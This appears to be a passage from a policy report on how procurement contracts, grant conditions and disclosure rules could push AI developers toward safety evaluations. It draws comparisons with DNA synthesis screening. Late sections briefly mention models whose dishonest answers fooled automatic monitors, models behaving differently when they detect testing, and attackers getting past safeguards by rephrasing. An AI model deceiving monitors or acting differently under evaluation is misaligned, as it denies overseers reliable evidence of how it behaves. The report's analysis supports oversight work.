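The required notices about model changes relate more closely to safety. A contractor must give 30 days' written notice before a material change, such as replacing the LLM. If a provider announces that it will withdraw a model, the contractor must tell the agency within five business days. The contractor must also report, within seven calendar days, any material change that significantly weakens safety guardrails or makes answers more biased or less accurate.

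The seven-day notice addresses the problem that a product can change after its evaluation, which the Orange Book's ratings handled badly. It could also give contractors a reason to test their safeguards before and after each update. However, a contractor that doesn't test may never notice that an update weakened its safeguards, and contractors and agencies could disagree about what counts as "material". The March draft required the notice to describe the evaluation approach, which would have let an agency see whether the contractor had run a proper test or only tried a few prompts.

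Contractors must also disclose whether anyone has modified or configured the LLM to meet a foreign government's request or requirements. This would expose, for example, a model changed to avoid a subject that a foreign government censors. Read literally, the requirement would also cover a model whose developer added safeguards to comply with the EU's AI Act. An agency would learn that someone had changed the model, but it would need test results from before and after the change to find out whether the model became safer.

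### Records of what a model did

Some AI systems search files, consult other software or work through several stages before they answer. The contractor must give the agency a summary of the steps that such a system records, both on screen, if the product has a user interface, and through an interface that other software can read. The agency also gets an audit trail. MeriTalk notes that the clause doesn't require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning.

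GSA's first draft, from March, required more. The system had to explain why it had sent a question to one model rather than another, and give links and excerpts for the sources behind an answer. The final wording is easier to satisfy, because a contractor can summarise whatever its system already logs. If a benefits assistant wrongly rejects someone, these records could still help an official find out which document it misread. But they are most useful after a mistake, and would do little to help a buyer predict new ones.

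### The government's right to test

The strongest safety provision lets the government run its own automated tests on the LLM for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. The government may also suspend use of the model at any time. In June it could suspend use only until the contractor had fixed the performance problems, so GSA strengthened its own position here while relaxing contractors' duties. The clause also overrides a contractor's commercial terms, so a vendor couldn't rely on its usual terms of service to refuse a test.

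An agency that can test a product itself doesn't have to rely on the vendor's claims. The March draft would have let the government test the system as deployed for its users. This would avoid the mismatch in the OpenAI cyber result, where the evaluators had switched off filters that most customers have. Testing after purchase also avoids the Orange Book's queue, because vendors can sell without waiting for a rating.

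But the government doesn't have to use its right to test. An agency without evaluators probably never will, and vendors will notice if no agency does. Automated tests also tend to use questions that a computer can mark. They are less suited to finding out what a determined attacker could do with a model over several days, which usually takes skilled people.

Vendors may not learn much from the tests either. The March draft classified all government benchmarks and methods as government data, which GSA had no obligation to share. GSA has a good reason to withhold them, since a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass. ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) asked GSA to disclose the benchmarks, and speakers at the July public session raised the same concern, according to Alston & Bird. As a compromise, GSA could publish the categories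 and scoring rules but keep the questions secret.

The list of subjects to be tested is also vague. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. The clause doesn't define a passing score for safety either, and a vendor can't design a product to meet a standard that an official may invent after the sale. "Criteria creep" caused roughly the same problem for computer makers.

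### How much of the clause is about safety?

Most of the clause deals with data, ownership and suppliers. Contractors must keep government data in approved places and separate from other customers' data, must not train models on it without permission, and must delete it when the contract ends. They must also let agencies export it in standard formats so the agencies can switch vendors. Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) also describes new protections that let contractors keep their existing technology and most general improvements to their models.

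Two provisions deal directly with safety: the government's right to test and the seven-day notice of weakened guardrails. The same was true of the March draft, which used the word "safety" only twice in nine pages. GSA called that draft "Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems". The titles of later versions refer only to safeguarding data within LLMs, which is more accurate.

Agencies could learn something about safety from contractors' documents. Under the March draft, they could request system cards, known limitations, performance figures and anything else their impact assessments required. But the draft covered "existing commercial documentation", so a contractor with no safety results would have had none to hand over. It also required the government not to disclose confidential material unless the law required disclosure. In June, GSA added explicit protection for source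 code, model weights and trade secrets. According to Will, the final version still lets agencies request documents and testing methods related to the unbiased AI principles, even though GSA removed the list of those principles.

The first draft of the clause contained hardly anything about safety evaluation, so industry's comments can't explain why the clause now contains so little. In response to the comments, GSA mainly reduced the number of contracts and suppliers covered and the effort that contractors must make on neutrality. By June, it had also dropped one term that could have made models less safe, a ban on refusing government requests because of a vendor's own policies (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*).

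To require safety evaluation, GSA could build on a contract term that already reaches many vendors, a list of suppliers to pass the term to, and a right to test. It would need to name the evaluations it wants and extend the term to developers that never handle government data. It could do both in the formal rulemaking that follows, which will include another round of public comment.

### Other public buyers

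Local governments have less money for AI but ask more directly about how a system performs. San José in California started the GovAI Coalition in 2023 so that public agencies could share policies and contract terms. Its AI FactSheet has 23 questions for vendors, including what data they used for training and testing, how they measured performance and bias, and under what conditions the system works poorly. Agencies read the answers, but no outside body checks them. Researchers have begun to study how complete the answers are.

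Small buyers who share one form get answers that a vendor wouldn't prepare for any of them alone, as with the accessibility template. The questions suit products that make predictions or sort cases, such as software that reads licence plates. They suit general-purpose models less well, because the worst uses of those models may be unrelated to the job a town bought them for.

European public bodies can use model contract clauses that procurement specialists drafted with the European Commission's support and updated in 2025. The full version, for high-risk AI, makes many of the AI Act's duties contractual obligations to the buyer. The vendor must manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, allow human oversight and meet agreed levels of accuracy, and the buyer can have the system audited. A lighter version covers AI that is not high-risk. Both are voluntary, so a public body can delete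 the parts that a vendor resists.

The European clauses are most useful before December 2027, when the Act's own rules for high-risk uses begin to apply. Until then, a hospital that adopts the full version can use its contract to enforce requirements that regulators can't yet enforce. At least on paper, its rights are stronger than those a US agency gets from the GSA clause, because the vendor has to manage and document the system's risks whether or not the buyer asks. But audits cost money, so a small public body may never use its right to one.

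South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, directs government bodies to give priority to high-impact AI products whose providers have assessed the likely effects on people's basic rights. High-impact uses include medical devices, loan decisions and hiring. A product without an assessment can still win the contract, so the effect on vendors will depend on how much weight officials give the preference. The assessment examines how a particular use affects people's rights, which overlaps only partly with testing whether the model can do serious harm.

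### Private buyers

Companies seldom publish their contracts, but some publish rules for suppliers. Microsoft requires some suppliers of AI systems to hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An outside auditor checks that the supplier has policies, assigns responsibility and reviews its risks. That is a more independent check than most public buyers require. But the auditor doesn't test the model, so a well-organised supplier could pass even if its model has weak safeguards.

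Vendors can show the same certificate to other customers, so the standard could spread as LEED did, through a profession of auditors and consultants who prepare companies for it. Buyers who want safety results would have to ask for them separately, and a certified vendor may find it easier to argue that it has done enough.

Universities, banks and hospitals usually rely on shared questionnaires. American universities use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit, whose fourth version added questions about AI. Banks often send vendors the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire, which also covers AI, and the Coalition for Health AI offers hospitals a model card template. The university and bank forms began as checks on security and privacy. Most of their questions are still about whether a vendor has a policy or process, and the vendor can often answer them with "yes"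 and a link.

The health template is more specific, because a hospital needs to know how well a tool works on patients like its own. In all three cases, the vendor supplies the answers and the customer decides whether to check them. Large banks have staff who test models before using them, partly because their regulators expect it. A small college may file the form without checking the answers.

None of these public or private conditions requires a developer to test for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or weapons, and show the buyer the results. A buyer with a right to check usually has to find the staff to do so.

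| Condition | What the vendor shows | Who sees it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memo M-26-04 | system card, use policy, user resources | the agency | the agency, if it has the staff |
| GSA clause | data protection, incidents, changes to the model, documents on request | the contracting officer | mostly the contractor; the government may run tests |
| GovAI FactSheet | answers on data, performance and bias | the local agency | nobody by default |
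| EU model clauses, full version | risk management, documentation, logs | the public body | the buyer, if it orders an audit |
| South Korea's preference | an assessment of effects on rights | the government buyer | depends on who did the assessment |
| Microsoft's supplier rules | a management certificate, for some suppliers | Microsoft | an outside auditor, who doesn't test the model |
| Shared questionnaires | the vendor's own answers | each customer | the customer, if it has the staff |

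## What have funders required of AI and other risky research?

A research funder decides whether to pay before the work starts, when researchers can still change a dangerous design, whereas a buyer usually sees an AI system once the developer has finished it. But the funder has nothing to test yet, and it can influence only people who want its money. It also loses most of that influence once it has paid, which is why Wellcome kept back the last instalment of its grants to enforce open access.

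Stanford University makes AI researchers address the risks of their projects before it releases certain grants. The US government has told biologists with federal grants to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that check orders for signs of danger. The DNA rule is probably the better guide to how funders could influence AI developers, because it put pressure on companies that received no grants.

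### Stanford's review

University ethics boards protect people who take part in a study, but they don't usually consider what the finished technology could do to everyone else. Stanford set up its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to fill that gap, starting with grants from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute.

Applicants for Stanford HAI grants submit a short statement with their proposal that explains what could go wrong, who could be harmed and what they will do about it. A panel from several disciplines comments on their plans, points out risks they missed and may ask for more detail. The institute pays only after the researchers complete this process. The panel mostly advises researchers, but it tells the institute if it thinks a project's benefits don't justify its risks. According to Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, the institute also considers the panel's recommendations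 when choosing whom to fund.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, according to *ESR* (2021). Stanford HAI (2024) told the US National Science Foundation (NSF) that by November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth over $67 million. Bias came up in 80% of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%.

One team wanted to build an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. While filling in the statement, the researchers realised that someone could use the algorithm to find poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel encouraged them to do more. After consulting officials, companies and other scientists, the researchers concluded that existing guidance was inadequate and asked the panel for help. The panel then developed a framework for dealing with misuse of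 AI in biomedicine.

When the organisers surveyed and interviewed researchers after the first year, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the researchers were judging their own behaviour, they may have wanted more grants from the same institute, and there was no comparison group. Comparing what they had promised with what they built would be more informative.

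Researchers also tend to be poor at spotting ethical problems in their own work, according to earlier evidence cited in *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. If so, the panel probably contributes more than the written statement does, and a funder that copied only the statement would save money but lose the more useful part.

There is little sign that other universities have copied the review. In 2021 its organisers were considering requests to extend it to fields such as bioengineering. In 2024 they urged the NSF to ask applicants about possible harms and recruit reviewers who could judge the answers, but they named no other university that had made the process a condition of its grants. Cost may be one reason. A panel's comments on one project are of little use to anyone else, unlike a vendor's test results, so each funder needs its own panel.

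### How grantees came to carry a rule to DNA suppliers

A laboratory can order DNA by sending a supplier a text file with the sequence it wants. Suppliers that screen orders compare each sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate use for any worrying sequence. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces this practice to companies that began screening voluntarily in the early 2000s. Five large suppliers formed a consortium with a common protocol in 2009, and the US government published voluntary guidance a year later.

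Voluntary screening put careful suppliers at a disadvantage. The price of DNA kept falling, but experts who could investigate a flagged order remained expensive. Gammack, whose own company sells synthetic DNA, writes in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that suppliers that skip screening "may win the order". *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that by 2024 major suppliers commonly screened orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently.

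In 2006, government advisers suggested that federal grants should depend on buying synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. The White House adopted the idea in OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). From 26 April 2025, researchers could spend federal research money on synthetic DNA only at suppliers that had attested to following the framework. The White House expected other funders to adopt similar requirements.

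The government didn't have to regulate any supplier to do this, because it could tell the suppliers' customers which suppliers to buy from. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* estimates that roughly three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal funding. That is far more than the 15% of revenue that the hypothetical AI vendor needed before it would comply, but it is a share of customers rather than sales. Drug companies also buy a lot of DNA, and a supplier that sold mainly to them could have ignored the rule.

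Suppliers responded, at least in their written commitments. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* cites the restriction on grant recipients as background to the company's promise to comply. The suppliers' consortium revised its protocol in September 2024, partly to match the framework. Mehta and Hopkins argue that the rule also gave foreign suppliers a reason to screen, since American customers make 30% to 40% of the world's purchases. Large Chinese suppliers such as BGI screen to the consortium's standards, but the consortium was promoting screening long before the rule, so American grants may not be the reason.

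A supplier also needed only an attestation. In a test published in May 2024, researchers sent disguised orders for material related to a dangerous virus to 38 suppliers, and 36 were willing to provide it. Twelve of the 36 belonged to the consortium. The consortium objected that the suppliers knew the orders came from prominent laboratories at MIT, which is a fair point because checking the customer is part of screening. The test suggests that a supplier could sign in good faith and still miss a dangerous order, though it can't show whether the rule worked because it took place before the rule applied. The government had asked two agencies to develop standards and stress tests, but neither had finished by January 2025, when the new Trump administration revoked the order behind the framework.

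### What happened after May 2025

President Trump signed a further order on biological research on 5 May 2025, nine days after the buying rule took effect. It asked for a stricter replacement for the 2024 framework by August. Epstein and colleagues say the order rescinded the framework, but the health department's page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, says only that agencies would revise or replace it. Researchers told Epstein and colleagues they were unsure which rules still applied.

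Some companies seem to have carried on as if the framework were still in force. Eurofins Genomics, a supplier, told customers that requirements for screening short pieces of DNA would become stricter in October 2026. Early that month, Ram (2026) still expected the framework's next stage to begin on 13 October, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, although the guidance that suppliers needed had not appeared. Screening may have continued after confidence in the rule faded, but suppliers also had good reason to expect a replacement and may not have wanted to dismantle a system they would soon need again.

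The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy's main change as a move from attestation to checks by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department will also keep a public list of approved suppliers, so researchers won't need to judge a supplier's screening themselves.

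| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| What a supplier must do to qualify | sign an attestation | use a screening service that NIST has verified, and check customers |
| Outside tests | planned, but agencies never developed them | NIST will test screening services and suppliers |
| How long suppliers keep records | at least 3 years | at least 8 years |
| Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory | rules on selling them | the machine must also refuse jobs that a verified service has not authorised |
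| When the buying rule applies | from April 2025 | in full from October 2027 |

The policy includes a flow-down, meaning that it also binds organisations that receive federal life-science money through another grantee. Grantees that break the policy can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. That gives universities a strong reason to control where their staff buy DNA, which few would have done under a voluntary guideline.

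NIST could become a bottleneck, as the Orange Book's rating centre did. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that NIST's duties under the policy depend on available funding, and that Drew Endy of Stanford doubts it will get enough money for so much work in so little time. Technology may also move faster than the standards. Monrad and colleagues (2026) warn in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that AI agents may already make many screening protocols inadequate without further fixes, while the policy requires a review only every four years.

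Privately funded laboratories can still buy from any supplier. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, one of the researchers who ran the 2024 test, hopes that suppliers will screen all their customers anyway. Some probably will, because running two systems is awkward. But much of the cost of screening comes with each flagged order, so a supplier can save money by screening only the customers it has to. Evaluations required by some AI buyers should extend to other customers more easily, because most of their cost is fixed.

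NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier, and major American suppliers support such a law. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed an open letter supporting it, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Companies that already pay for screening have an interest in making their competitors pay too. The grant condition may have strengthened that interest but didn't create it, since suppliers were already lobbying for well-defined regulation in 2006.

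### What AI funders and investors ask for

Most public evidence on AI funders concerns what applicants must write, and much of it is several years old. The NSF, UK Research and Innovation and the EU's Horizon 2020 programme all asked applicants to describe the effects of their research. But their criteria mostly used phrases such as "public benefit", which gave applicants little reason to mention harm, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021). The NSF's instructions still emphasised benefits in November 2024, when the Stanford group asked the agency to add questions about harm. Horizon Europe, which replaced Horizon 2020, does ask applicants about the ethical risks of AI they plan to develop or use.

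None of these requirements, including Stanford's, makes researchers run a safety evaluation on a finished model and publish the results. A grantee can meet them with a thoughtful description of the model, even if nobody tests it.

Some philanthropic funders pay for safety evaluations instead of requiring them. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, invited proposals in 2025 for better tests of what AI models can do. This funding produces tests but doesn't make any developer use them.

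Public programmes that give researchers free computing time, such as the US National AI Research Resource pilot, could release the time in stages and hold back the last stage until the researchers had tested their model. Withholding computing time is much easier than recovering a grant that a laboratory has already spent.

Investors tend to ask how companies manage AI. In 2023, Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, said publicly that it expects boards to oversee AI risks and companies to be open about how they use AI. This is a much weaker demand than asking a developer for the results of a cyberattack test. Investors in private companies may ask for more, but their contracts are seldom public, so outsiders can't tell how often they do.

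### Can grants reach frontier developers?

Developers pay for most frontier models with private capital, so a condition on research grants would rarely bind them directly. But a funder could follow the DNA rule's approach and let its grantees spend grant money only on AI models whose developers have published certain safety evaluations. As with DNA, it could keep a list of acceptable models so that researchers wouldn't have to read the evaluations themselves.

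The pressure on developers would be much weaker than on DNA suppliers, because researchers are a large part of the market for synthetic DNA, whereas frontier developers sell mainly to businesses and the public. A developer would probably not run an expensive new test to keep its academic customers, though it might publish results it already had. The rule would also need exceptions, because safety researchers often study old or freely downloadable models for their weak safeguards, and nobody may be willing to produce evaluations for those models.

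Funders can influence smaller laboratories more easily. A university team that retrains a downloadable model can remove its safeguards, on purpose or by accident, and then release it publicly. State laws on frontier models would usually not cover such a team. A funder could require testing before release and include the cost in the grant, so the team would not be in the position of the small vendor that can't afford a $0.9m evaluation.

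A funder can also attach its condition to an institution instead of a project. A July 2026 US policy on dangerous biological research requires institutions that take federal life-science money to assess all their life-science projects and monitor some that have no federal funding, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. A similar rule for AI would cover a model that a university trained with a company's money. It would also burden universities considerably, even though most of their AI projects pose no serious danger.

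Grants may influence frontier developers most by funding shared evaluations and training evaluators. If a funder pays researchers to build an evaluation and requires them to share it, developers, buyers and auditors can use it without paying to design their own. The funder would have to let the researchers withhold details that could help an attacker or let a developer train its model to pass. Grants also pay to train people who later work for developers, auditors and government agencies, where competent evaluators are scarce. These effects would take years to appear and would be difficult to measure, and a developer could still decline to use the evaluations.

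Investors are the funders that frontier developers need most. A large investor could refuse to fund a developer until it had seen the results of specified tests, and could also ask the developer to publish them. But an investor has a reason to keep bad results private if it expects them to lower the value of its shares. If several investors want to buy into the same developer, one that insists on publication may also lose its place to another that doesn't.

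## Do the disclosures buyers receive show how safe a system is?

Most conditions that AI buyers impose today produce a document written by the vendor, and few buyers check it. Researchers have examined the questionnaires that vendors fill in for local governments, large developers' public documents, and the model cards that accompany downloadable models. Few of these documents contain enough information for a buyer to judge how safe a system is.

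### What vendors tell local governments

In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 copies of the GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet that vendors had completed by October 2025. The researchers, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, also interviewed nine people who work for vendors and ten who work for public agencies.

Two researchers scored each sheet on four subjects, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit. A score of 1 meant little or no relevant information, and 3 meant a substantive answer. Vendors did best at explaining what their product is for, but only 16 of the 39 sheets scored 3 on that subject. On training data, 22 sheets scored 1, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images".

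Of the 39 sheets, 21 gave no performance results. In 18 of those, the vendor mentioned a measure such as accuracy but gave no figure. Vendors that did give figures usually called their test data "internal" or "proprietary" without describing it further. One claimed 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". An official buying a chatbot to answer questions about housing benefit couldn't tell from this whether the test questions were hard, or what happened in the other 10% of cases. If the chatbot invented entitlements in those cases rather than just admitting it didn't know, someone who relied on its answers could lose their home.

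None of the vendors tested on a public dataset, so outsiders can't repeat the tests or use them to compare two products. Some vendors answered the question about performance with a marketing claim, such as a 70% to 90% cut in the time it takes to write a report. That may be a real benefit, but it doesn't show whether the reports are correct.

Other vendors may well disclose less, because these 39 chose to deal with a coalition that promotes disclosure. The scores also measure only how much a vendor wrote. Nobody tested the products to check the answers, which is the same gap as in accessibility reports.

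### Why vendors hold back

Vendors told the researchers they treat anything they write to a government as public. The coalition posts many completed sheets in a searchable registry, and competitors can request others under public-records laws. Vendors see their prompts and methods of adapting a model as their main advantage over rivals, and small firms without lawyers worry about legal trouble. The registry also works as a marketplace, so a sheet may be the first thing a customer learns about a product, and few companies would start with a list of its failures.

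Many vendors also can't answer some of the questions, because they build on another company's model and know little about how that company trained it. Building on another company's model is common well beyond local government. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used AI agents and found that nearly all of them run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Only those three developers could answer many of the questions that buyers ask hundreds of vendors.

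But secrecy and dependence don't explain why so many sheets contain no results, because a vendor can report how often its product makes mistakes without revealing a single prompt. The 18 sheets that mention a measure without a figure could come from vendors that never ran the test, disliked the result, or assumed nobody would use it. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, though some evidence supports the last. One city finance specialist said they didn't want to "get technical" and cared only whether the product solves the problem. The coalition mainly checks that sheets are complete. Suppliers who answer carbon questionnaires also seem to put in less effort when they expect nobody to read the answers.

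Kuehnert and colleagues still think the sheets are useful for starting a conversation. Even a vague answer gives an official something specific to ask about. For example, one vendor wrote that it manages bias through mandatory human review, and a city could then ask who the reviewers are and how often they overrule the system. An agency employee described a vendor that answered imperfectly but honestly because it "felt safe in the relationship".

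This defence of the form is reasonable for a city with staff who can ask follow-up questions. A small town may never ask them, and answers that a vendor gives in a meeting don't help the next buyer. The researchers advise the coalition not to certify vendors based on the sheets alone, and suggest adding independent audits, pilots and tests.

### What large developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 large developers on whether they publish 100 items of information, from the sources of their training data to how they handle misuse. The average score was 40.7, down from 58 in 2024.

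The fall in the average score is smaller than it looks. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) kept only 9 of its 100 items the same. Another 55 were new, and the rest were revised, often to make them stricter. The index also covered four companies for the first time. All four scored badly, and without them the average would have been 49. Companies also cooperated less, with 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit a report on themselves, compared with 74% a year earlier.

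But some of the decline is real. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplies its computing power, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped giving the size of its training data. Each had published that information in 2024.

The Index counts only public information, and buyers may be getting more than that. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes developers as increasingly sharing information in private. A bank with a confidentiality agreement could therefore know more about the model it uses than it did in 2024, even though the developer's public score fell.

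Twelve of the 13 developers in the Index released capability test results with their models, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI released risk test results. IBM alone also released the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat its risk tests. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability scores attract customers, while risk results could help someone sue the developer.

A 2026 edition does not seem to have appeared yet. In mid-October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) was still reporting the 2025 results. Those results cover models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, and predate both California's disclosure law and the EU's power to fine developers, so developers may publish more about risks now.

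### Do business customers get more?

The four developers that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on the Index, on average, as the rest, which seems to show that buyers already have influence. The averages in this table are calculated from the published scores. The last column shows the share of the Index's five items on risk that the companies disclosed.

| Main customers | Companies and scores | Average | Items on risk |
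|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | IBM 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, Amazon 39 | 68.0 | 60% |
| Businesses and consumers | Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, Mistral 18, xAI 14 | 30.3 | 23% |
| Consumers | Meta 31, Midjourney 14 | 22.5 | 10% |

Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more disclosure because a company that builds on a model takes on the model's risks. A consumer choosing a chatbot has little use for a list of training data. IBM advertises its models as more trustworthy than its rivals'.

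The gap is unlikely to be luck, since four companies picked at random from the 13 would include the top three only about one time in 70. But the researchers compared companies in at least six ways, including by region and by whether they release their models for download, and making more comparisons raises the odds that at least one will show a striking gap by chance.

A bigger problem is that the average for business-focused developers covers only four companies that volunteered to report on themselves, and none that refused. Six of the other nine developers had not volunteered, and the researchers scored them on whatever information they could find. One company declined, saying this kind of transparency isn't appropriate for firms that sell to enterprises, which is the opposite of what one would expect if buyers were pressing for transparency.

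Volunteering doesn't explain the whole gap, because Google, OpenAI and Meta also wrote their own reports and average 36, far below 68. Effort could explain more of it, since AI21 Labs gained 19 points by adding to and correcting its disclosures after it saw its first scores. It may have made that effort because of its customers, but the Index can't show that.

What a company could lose by disclosing fits the scores better than its size does. The high scorers include IBM, which is huge, and two start-ups, Writer and AI21 Labs. IBM and Writer put the cost of their models at about $10 million and $7–8 million, so they have fewer expensive secrets to protect than a frontier developer. Amazon also sells mainly to businesses, but it competes with the largest developers and scores about the same as Google. The gap between the high scorers and the large developers is widest on training data and computing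 power, where large developers have the most to fear from copyright suits and rivals.

The timing also casts some doubt on the buyer-pressure explanation. In 2023 AI21 Labs scored 25 and Amazon 12, among the lowest in that year's Index. If they were already selling mainly to businesses, having business customers wasn't enough to make them open. Their customers could have become more demanding since then, but to show this, researchers would need to know when customers began asking for disclosure and compare these companies with similar developers whose customers didn't ask.

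The advantage also shrinks on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed 60% of the items on risk, the same as AI21 Labs and more than Amazon and Writer, which each disclosed 40%. A hospital that chose Writer over OpenAI because Writer scored 72 and OpenAI 35 would have got less information about risk. Staufer and colleagues found a similar pattern among 30 AI agents. The large frontier developers reported the most, while platforms for businesses tended to treat safety as a matter of legal compliance and data security. The developers of 25 of the agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests.

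Business customers mostly ask about data and legal risk, and they may well have made some developers more open about those subjects. That would fit what public and private contracts contain today. If so, buyers could also get safety results by asking for them, but the Index doesn't show this, and four companies are too few to support much of a conclusion.

### Model cards for downloadable models

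Many smaller vendors start from a model they downloaded from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and have only its model card to rely on. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed 100 of these cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, computing needs and performance. Only about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, many of them superficially.

The sample included many kinds of model, and a missing safety section matters less for software that sorts photographs than for a general chatbot. But a buyer would still struggle to compare the cards, because the cards and the documents of five frontier models used 947 different section headings between them, including 97 for information about how to use the model.

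Mamirov and colleagues also had three language models score the documentation of 50 models. xAI scored around 80%, among the best, although it had tied for last place in the Transparency Index with 14 out of 100. Part of the difference may reflect better disclosure, since the Index scored Grok 3 and xAI published a model card for Grok 4.1 in November 2025. The two scores also measure different things. The automated score gives 45% of its weight to safety tests and severe risks, while the Index includes many items about data, energy use and customers. Neither score involves checking whether a developer's claims are true. A buyer that wrote a minimum transparency score into a contract would get very different vendors depending on which of the two it used.

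### What makes a test result interpretable

Some documents contain safety results, but a number alone is hard to use. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, give the example of a developer who claims that its model refuses 94% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. To judge this claim, a reader needs the requests, the rule for what counts as a refusal, and the exact model version. Developers often withhold the requests and the instructions given to the people who scored the answers. Even a careful developer can score answers wrongly. The researchers cite a study in which models' dishonest answers fooled every automatic monitor it tested.

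The reader also needs to know what result would have counted as a failure, and the developer should preferably have set that threshold before testing. Refusing 94% of harmful requests might be good enough if users only make them by accident. But if an attacker keeps rephrasing a request and each attempt has an independent 6% chance of success, the attacker would succeed within 20 attempts about 71% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower, but a tool that faces determined attackers needs a different threshold from one that doesn't. When developers report that a model gives no significant help with weapons, they almost never publish the test procedure or explain why they chose the threshold.

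Test settings matter just as much, as with the OpenAI model that the UK's AI Security Institute tested with cyber filters off. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists what a developer could give outside evaluators, including the model's standing instructions, the tools it could use, its safeguards, the methods testers used to draw out its abilities, and any internal results that conflict with the published ones. Full transcripts would help evaluators catch mistakes, but they could contain hazardous details that the developer would have to remove.

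Buyers should also ask whether a vendor's results all come from the same settings. Stanford HAI reports research in which making a model safer made it less accurate. A vendor could therefore quote a safety score from cautious settings and an accuracy score from permissive ones, even though the product a customer uses would not achieve both.

Buyers can easily mistake one version's results for another's. IBM has the best score in the Index's history, but the risk results that Wan and colleagues quote from IBM's report are for Granite 3.0, and the model they assessed was Granite 3.3. The newer model may be just as safe, but a buyer couldn't tell from the older model's results.

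Finally, a test's results depend on who ran it and how hard they tried. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that most evaluations of AI risk tend to underestimate the worst case. It mentions a large competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently, according to an international report cited by Vishwarupe and colleagues. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that evaluations differ greatly in rigour. A buyer therefore can't safely rank two models by results from different evaluators.

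### When a document is enough

A buyer can use a vendor's document to rule out a product. If the vendor writes that its assistant isn't suitable for medical advice, a clinic looking for that can reject it without reading further. Bad results in the document are also fairly believable, since a vendor has little reason to invent them. And the document gives the buyer a written claim to check against later tests or, if the contract refers to it, to enforce.

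Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that developers should claim less when nobody outside the company can review their evidence, even in confidence. A developer could still describe its test, but not use a good result to argue that a model is safe enough to release. The proposal is for a scientific conference, but a buyer could follow the same rule and treat a result that outsiders can't review as the vendor's opinion.

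Buyers can test for common errors themselves. A benefits office could run a chatbot on 300 past cases for which it knows the right answer. If the chatbot gets all of them right, and the cases resemble future ones, the office can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. The office would need about 30,000 cases to show in the same way that an error happens less than once in 10,000 cases. Few buyers have that many cases with known answers, so they won't learn much about rare disasters from their own tests.

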